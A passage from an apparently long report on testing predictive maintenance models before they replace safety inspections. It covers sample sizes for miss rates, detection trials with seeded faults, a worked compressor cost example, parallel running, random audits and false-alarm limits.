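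The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to December 2, 2027, for this category, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. The duties include risk management, logging, human oversight and suitable accuracy. They include no rule for how many hours of uptime could justify a missed failure, so a company could formally comply while using a model whose objective undervalues safety, unless the company's risk assessment examined that objective.

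### Reviewing the interval itself

Since 2025, after the axle box failure on the East-West Line, Singapore's Land Transport Authority has required that changes to maintenance intervals be reviewed before operators use them. The rule applies whatever the reason for the change, so a longer interval needs review whether the operator justifies it with a model, a fleet average or a shortage of spare trains.

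Prior review would have been useful in several of the accidents described earlier, where people extended intervals without examining the part concerned. But it works only if reviewers ask for evidence about that part. The FAA accepted Alaska's longer greasing interval and approved Boeing's request to postpone the MD-11 inspection.

Such a rule is harder to apply to a prediction model, because the model may propose a different date for every part every night, and reviewing each one would be impractical. A regulator could instead approve the model along with a maximum interval, and require a new review if the operator wants to exceed the maximum or retrain the model. The interval should run from the last completed inspection. Otherwise, the model could repeatedly postpone the same task by a few days, too little each time for anyone to question.

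## How acceptance tests should weigh misses against uptime

Operators and regulators use acceptance tests to decide whether to rely on a prediction model. Before a regulator approves a model and a maximum interval, it needs to know how often the model misses dangerous faults. The precision of a test's estimate of this miss rate depends mainly on how many real faults the test includes.

### What a clean test proves

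If a model misses a share p of faults, and the faults in the test are independent, it has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of catching all n of them. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below p, the test needs enough faults that a model with a miss rate of p would catch them all no more than 5% of the time:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

The last column of the table gives the larger number needed if the model may miss one fault and still pass.

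| Miss rate to rule out | Faults needed, none missed | Faults needed, one missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Aircraft engineers already use the first row for crack inspections. According to AFGROW's *Sample Size Requirements*, an inspection method has to find all 29 cracks in a set of 29 of a given size to demonstrate 90% detection with 95% confidence.

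Smaller tests provide much weaker evidence. The two turbofan models each missed one engine in 25, a measured miss rate of 4%. But a model with a true miss rate of about 18% would still have a 5% chance of doing at least as well, so the test can't rule out a rate that high.

Good models can also fail the 29-fault test. A model with a true miss rate of 1% would fail about a quarter of the time, and its developers would want to try again. AFGROW warns against inspecting the same 29 cracks twice and counting them as 58, because repeat inspections of the same crack are not independent. Repeating the test with new faults can also mislead. If developers submit ten models that each miss 10% of faults, there is a 38% chance that at least one passes, so a regulator should ask how many versions failed before the one that passed.

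### Why fleets have too few failures

A fleet with three dangerous failures a year would take about 10 years to reach 29, 100 years to reach 299 and 1,000 years to reach 2,995. Most operators have far fewer failures because they replace dangerous parts early. The NTSB found ten failures of the MD-11's engine-mount bearings before the crash in Louisville. Even if a model had caught all ten, its true miss rate could have been as high as 26%.

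Waiting for a long period without accidents doesn't solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. For an observer who knows nothing else about it, and assuming a constant failure rate, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

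After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. The observer would need to have seen a billion failure-free hours to expect a 50% chance of a billion more.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even if developers achieved such high reliability, nobody would know until the product had been in use for a very long time. Better statistics would not help, because the evidence does not exist. Experience with similar products adds some confidence, but not enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

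They wrote about design faults in software, but their reasoning also applies to a maintenance model whose misses lead to accidents. One solution they discuss is to design the surrounding system so that it doesn't need extremely reliable software. UK nuclear guidelines at the time did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail in fewer than one in 10,000 demands, however well it had been tested. For maintenance, this means keeping other protection, such as a second inspection method or a part that can carry its load while cracked. According to Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size*, a crack inspection that finds nine in ten flaws reduces the probability of a catastrophic failure only about tenfold, so other measures must provide the rest of the safety.

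### A limit on misses before anyone sees the savings

Industry standards leave the required amount of evidence open. SAE's *A Process for Utilizing Aerospace Propulsion Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit* states that it does not answer the question "how much mitigation and evidence are enough?" The operator and regulator have to decide how much is enough, and they should do so before they see the uptime results, because a large saving makes it tempting to accept a looser limit.

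They can work backwards from the accident they want to prevent:

allowed miss rate = tolerated failures per year ÷ dangerous faults arising per year

If a fleet develops one dangerous crack a year and the operator will tolerate one resulting failure in 20 years, the model may miss up to 5% of cracks. According to the table above, a test needs at least 59 cracks to prove that the model meets this limit. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) uses the same approach for a model that recognizes signs in camera images. It starts from the failure probability that a safety assessment allows the system, then calculates how often the model may miss the sign in a single image.

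That calculation assumes that misses in different images are independent. Suppose the model misses the sign in 10% of images, and the system fails if it misses at least three out of five. If the misses are independent, the system fails 0.9% of the time. If sun glare spoils all five images together, it could fail as much as 10% of the time. For maintenance models, setting the limit on whole failures is safer because repeated readings from one sensor are rarely independent.

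The operator needs a separate limit for each failure mode, or way a part can fail. The US Army requires that changes to inspections based on monitoring do not increase a system's baseline risk. If an operator applied this rule only to the total number of failures, it could offset a rise in deadly failures with a fall in harmless ones.

### What counts as a catch

A vibration sensor may take a thousand readings while one bearing fails, so a test that counts readings can make the evidence look stronger than it is. If a model flags every reading from nine such failures and none from a tenth, it scores 90% on 10,000 readings, but the test covers only ten failures.

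The US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), a handbook for testing inspection methods, explains this with a barrel of red and green apples. If five inspectors agree that one apple is red, they know no more about the share of red apples in the barrel than one inspector would. The same is true of any number of readings from one bearing.

An alarm should count as a catch only if it leaves enough time to act. If an operator needs ten days to get a crew and a spare part to an offshore turbine, an alarm three days before the failure is a miss, unless the operator can shut the turbine down safely in the meantime. The test has to measure the warning time. Wang and colleagues trained their bearing detector to anticipate faults a set time ahead, but note that the actual lead time depends on when the alarms come.

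For models that forecast remaining life, the test should also report errors near failure separately. Sharma does this for four sets of simulated engines, but an operator would also need to know how many of those errors were late.

### Trials with known faults

Dangerous failures are rare in service, so engineers have to create some. In a seeded-fault test, they install a part with a known fault on a rig, run it under realistic conditions and record what the monitoring system detects. Dempsey and Brandon, of NASA and the US Army, discuss using such tests together with faults found in service to justify replacing helicopter maintenance tasks with monitoring.

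A probability-of-detection trial measures how detection depends on the size of a fault. Parker, Koshti and colleagues (2022), in *Guidebook for the Design and Analysis of a NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation*, call the Defense Department's handbook the industry standard for such trials. Engineers prepare specimens with cracks of known sizes, mix in places without cracks, and have inspectors examine them all without knowing which are which. They then fit a curve to the results, such as

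POD(a) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(α + βa))

where POD(a) is the probability of detecting a crack of size a, and α and β are constants estimated from the trial. The main result is the crack size at which the trial shows at least 90% detection with 95% confidence. According to the Department of Defense, the aim is to determine "the largest crack the system can miss", not the smallest it can find.

For a prediction model, the horizontal axis could be the area of a spall or the depth of a crack. The operator could then base the inspection interval on the smallest size the model reliably detects, as aircraft engineers do in damage tolerance analysis.

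The handbook recommends at least 60 flawed places if the result is hit or miss and at least 40 if the equipment gives a graded signal, with three times as many places without flaws. The mix of flaw sizes also matters. If a model catches half of 20 faint faults and all of 80 obvious ones, its overall detection rate is 90%, but the obvious faults are almost no help in finding how faint a fault must be before the model starts to miss it.

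The trial should resemble ordinary use. The handbook recommends choosing inspectors and replaceable sensors at random, using the software and alarm levels planned for service, and not tuning the procedure to get a high score. It also warns against letting inspectors become familiar with the specimens. A development team can similarly become familiar with test data by adjusting its model after each result, so someone else should hold the final test set. The handbook calls for another trial if the procedure changes afterward, and retraining a model is such a change.

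Seeded faults can differ from real ones. According to the handbook, machined notches are not enough to judge how an inspection responds to real fatigue cracks. A test with flaking gears might well have shown that the Super Puma's chip detectors worked, but the gears that broke in the accidents had cracks that grew inward and shed little metal. A trial can test only the failure modes that engineers think of, so an operator should be slow to drop general inspections that might reveal others.

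### Missing data and failed sensors

Many studies test models on complete records, but sensors fail and data links drop out in service. If a model misses 5% of faults when it has data, but has none 8% of the time, it misses almost 13% overall, unless staff inspect the machine manually whenever data are missing. Sensor failures may also be more common when a machine is developing a fault, because heat and vibration can damage the sensor.

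An acceptance test should count a fault as missed if the model had no data and nobody inspected the part in time. Testers can replay recorded faults with one sensor removed, frozen at its last value or drifting slowly. They should report any results they exclude and explain why, as the Department of Defense recommends.

An acceptance test has to cover the whole process. The FAA (2012) describes helicopter monitoring as running "end-to-end", from collecting data on board to the result that supports the maintenance decision. In Singapore, the temperature sensor worked, but the controller dismissed its warning because the train number was missing. A test of the sensor alone would not have revealed this problem.

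### A model that wins on average and fails on cracks

Suppose an operator has 200 gas compressors. Each year, 80 develop leaking seals, 30 develop worn bearings and one develops a crack in the impeller, the spinning wheel that compresses the gas. A leak or a worn bearing only stops the machine, but a cracked impeller can burst and kill someone. The operator has set a limit of one burst in 20 years, so it can miss at most 5% of the cracks.

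Staff currently stop each compressor for a 12-hour inspection four times a year. They miss 10% of the leaks and worn bearings and 5% of the cracks. With the model, they would inspect once a year and respond to alarms, 100 of which would be false and take 12 hours each. They would miss only two leaks and one worn bearing a year, but 40% of the cracks.

Repairing a fault in time takes 20 hours. A missed leak or worn bearing causes a 60-hour outage, and a burst impeller causes a 500-hour one. Each hour of downtime costs $1,000, and the operator adds $5 million for the other harm from a burst. The last column shows a compromise in which staff use the model but still do four five-hour checks of the impeller each year.

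| | Current inspections | Model, one inspection a year | Model, impeller checks kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downtime per year | 12,300 h | 6,100 h | 9,000 h |
| Availability | 99.30% | 99.65% | 99.49% |
| Share of all faults missed | 10% | 3.1% | 2.7% |
| Share of cracks missed | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| Expected bursts | 1 in 20 years | 1 in 2.5 years | 1 in 20 years |
| Average cost per year | $12.5 million | $8.1 million | $9.2 million |

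The model with one inspection a year has the highest availability and the lowest average cost, and it misses less than a third as many faults as the current inspections. But it makes deadly bursts eight times as frequent. The overall miss rate doesn't reflect this because the cracks that cause bursts are only one in 111 faults.

A test on seeded cracks would expose the problem. If the model missed 12 of 30, the low end of the plausible range for its miss rate would still be about 25%, five times the limit.

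The operator should also check how far the decision depends on the assumed costs. Littlewood and Strigini recommend sensitivity and worst-case analyses as a minimum when the reliability of a computer system is uncertain. Here, the model is cheaper than the current inspections as long as the added harm from a burst costs less than about $17.6 million. The operator assumed $5 million, but a burst that killed several people could easily cost more than $17.6 million. The average cost therefore can't determine whether to accept the model, but the limit on bursts rules it out for impellers whatever cost is assumed.

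The compromise meets the limit and keeps more than half of the downtime savings. Aviation has a similar option. Rajamani (2025), in *Guidance for the Certification and Continued Airworthiness of IVHM Functions for Aviation*, gives the example of an engine with a new sensor that counts metal particles in the oil. The operator keeps the manual check of the chip detectors but does it every 500 flight hours instead of every 100.

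### Running the model alongside inspections

A model that passes these tests should then run in parallel, issuing forecasts while staff carry out every inspection on the old schedule. Each fault the inspectors find is a further test of the model. They should not know whether the model has raised an alarm, since they would probably look harder if it had, unless the alarm suggests immediate danger and staff have to act on it. After such an alarm, the workshop should take the part apart, which Rajamani calls the most direct way to check a monitoring system's analysis.

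In two years of parallel running, the compressor inspectors would find about 144 leaks, 54 worn bearings and two cracks. Those finds would be good evidence about leaks and reasonable evidence about bearings, but almost none about cracks. A longer trial would hardly help, so evidence about cracks has to come mainly from seeded faults.

Parallel running also gives a rough idea of how many faults both methods miss. If the two methods miss faults independently,

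total faults ≈ (found by inspectors × found by model) ÷ found by both

If inspectors find 90 faults, the model finds 80 and 72 of these are the same, the estimated total is 100. Together they found 98, which leaves about two that neither found. The true number is higher if the same faults are hard for both to find, as a crack behind a fastener might be.

### Longer intervals in steps

After parallel running, the operator can lengthen the interval a little at a time. Littlewood and Strigini accept that a series of small changes can build confidence if each stays in use long enough to produce a convincing record. They warn that this works only if each change has simple, well-understood effects. For maintenance, each step should last at least until many parts have reached the new interval and workshops have measured their wear.

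The operator should decide in advance what would make it return to the old interval. The US track-inspection waiver has such a rule, but it depends on one group of defects. A better rule would cover each dangerous failure mode and respond to early signs instead of accidents. In the compressor example, using the model raises the expected number of bursts from 0.05 to 0.4 a year, but there is a 45% chance of two years without one. An operator that waited for a burst would probably take years to notice the problem. It could instead go back if inspectors found a crack that the model had not flagged, or one larger than they used to find.

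### Random inspections to find what the model misses

Once staff inspect only the machines the model flags, they stop finding its misses. The operator can keep measuring misses by fully inspecting a random sample of the machines the model has cleared. The sample has to be random because supervisors might otherwise pick machines that are easy to reach or already due for other work.

The sample-size formula applies here too. If inspectors examine 299 randomly chosen machines and find no dangerous fault, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the cleared machines have one. This assumes that inspections catch every dangerous fault. If they catch only 90%, inspectors must examine 332 machines to give the same confidence. In a fleet of 2,000 cleared machines, a 1% limit would still allow up to 20 with dangerous faults. An audit of this size can reveal that a model is missing many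 faults, but it can't show that dangerous misses are very rare.

NASA's *NESC Develops Method for Estimating Risk When Reducing NDE* illustrates how much data a stricter limit requires. It uses records of 33,630 bolt-hole inspections over three years, in which inspectors found six crack-like flaws. Allowing for chance, up to 0.04% of holes could have a detectable flaw. NASA assumed conservatively that each such flaw would cause a failure if nobody looked for it. This risk is per hole, so for a part with 100 holes it could be as high as about 4%. NASA also requires continued monitoring to confirm that the manufacturing process has not changed. For machines in service, random inspections would provide this monitoring.

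Any missed fault that the audit finds should go into the training data and trigger a review of the interval. Parts with similar readings may have the same fault, so the operator should inspect them without waiting for the audit to sample them.

### Too many false alarms

Maintenance managers may object that a strict limit on misses will produce more false alarms than staff can handle. The objection is serious because staff who get too many false alarms may ignore real ones. The Department of Defense agrees that a good detection rate has little value if the false-alarm rate is unacceptable.

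False alarms need their own test, and a small test can be misleading. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports no false alarms from a safety monitor in 100 normal runs of a simulated self-driving car, but calculates that the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, a maintenance model assessing 200 compressors every day would raise about 2,600 false alarms a year. The Defense Department's handbook suggests at least 100 chances for a false alarm when the rate must be below 1%, but by the formula above, it takes 299 chances without a false alarm to show that the rate is that low.

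An operator can reduce the burden by responding to a weak alarm with a simple check, such as a second sensor reading, and stopping the machine only if the check confirms the fault. The test should then score the alarm and the check together, because the check may wrongly dismiss a real fault. For some failure modes, no alarm threshold will keep both misses and false alarms acceptably low. In those cases the objection is correct, and the operator should keep the inspection.

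### The cost of testing

According to the handbook, a trial covering every combination of conditions would cost too much and take too long. But only dangerous failure modes need the strictest tests, and manufacturers and operators can share specimens and results. Tests of equipment that gives a graded signal need fewer flawed specimens than hit-or-miss tests, and NASA has guidance for trials with fewer than the usual 29. Parker and colleagues describe how a trial with several inspectors can establish a flaw size that most qualified inspectors would detect, so that NASA doesn't have to test every inspector separately.

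The savings can also pay for the test. In the compressor example, dropping the extra impeller checks would save about 2,800 hours of downtime a year, worth $2.8 million. If each seeded crack cost $50,000, a test with 59 cracks would cost just under $3 million. If the model passed, the savings would cover this in little more than a year. An operator that can't justify the expense can keep the old inspection for that failure mode and use the model for the rest.

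However, no operator can afford thousands of seeded cracks, so if a failure mode requires a miss rate below 0.1%, this kind of test won't prove that a model is good enough to replace every other safeguard. Small operators may also be unable to pay for tests that large operators can afford, even if their models are just as good.

### Whether old inspections would pass

Another objection, which is partly true, is that regulators would hold models to a standard that existing inspections never had to meet. The Alaska Airlines wear measurements had been an accepted check for years, but the NTSB found that they had very low reliability. *Cost-Wise Readiness Enabled Through Condition Based Maintenance Plus (CBM+)*, on US Army aircraft, argues that maintenance intervals are often extraordinarily conservative because engineers set them long before monitoring was available.

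Engineers have tested some traditional inspections. AANC's *Reliability Assessment at Airline Inspection Facilities* describes an experiment measuring how well airline inspectors find cracks in fuselage joints with eddy currents, which are small electric currents that a crack disturbs. Traditional inspections have also been used for years, and an inspector may notice a problem that nobody had listed. A new model has neither advantage, which is a good reason to ask for more evidence before it replaces an inspection.

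The fairest test would run the model and the current inspection on the same faults and count misses by the same rules. If the inspection misses 30% of dangerous cracks and the model misses 10%, rejecting the model for exceeding a 5% limit would leave people at greater risk. The operator should then use the model alongside the inspection, and shorten the inspection interval or redesign the part until the two together meet the limit. These results would not yet justify inspecting less often.
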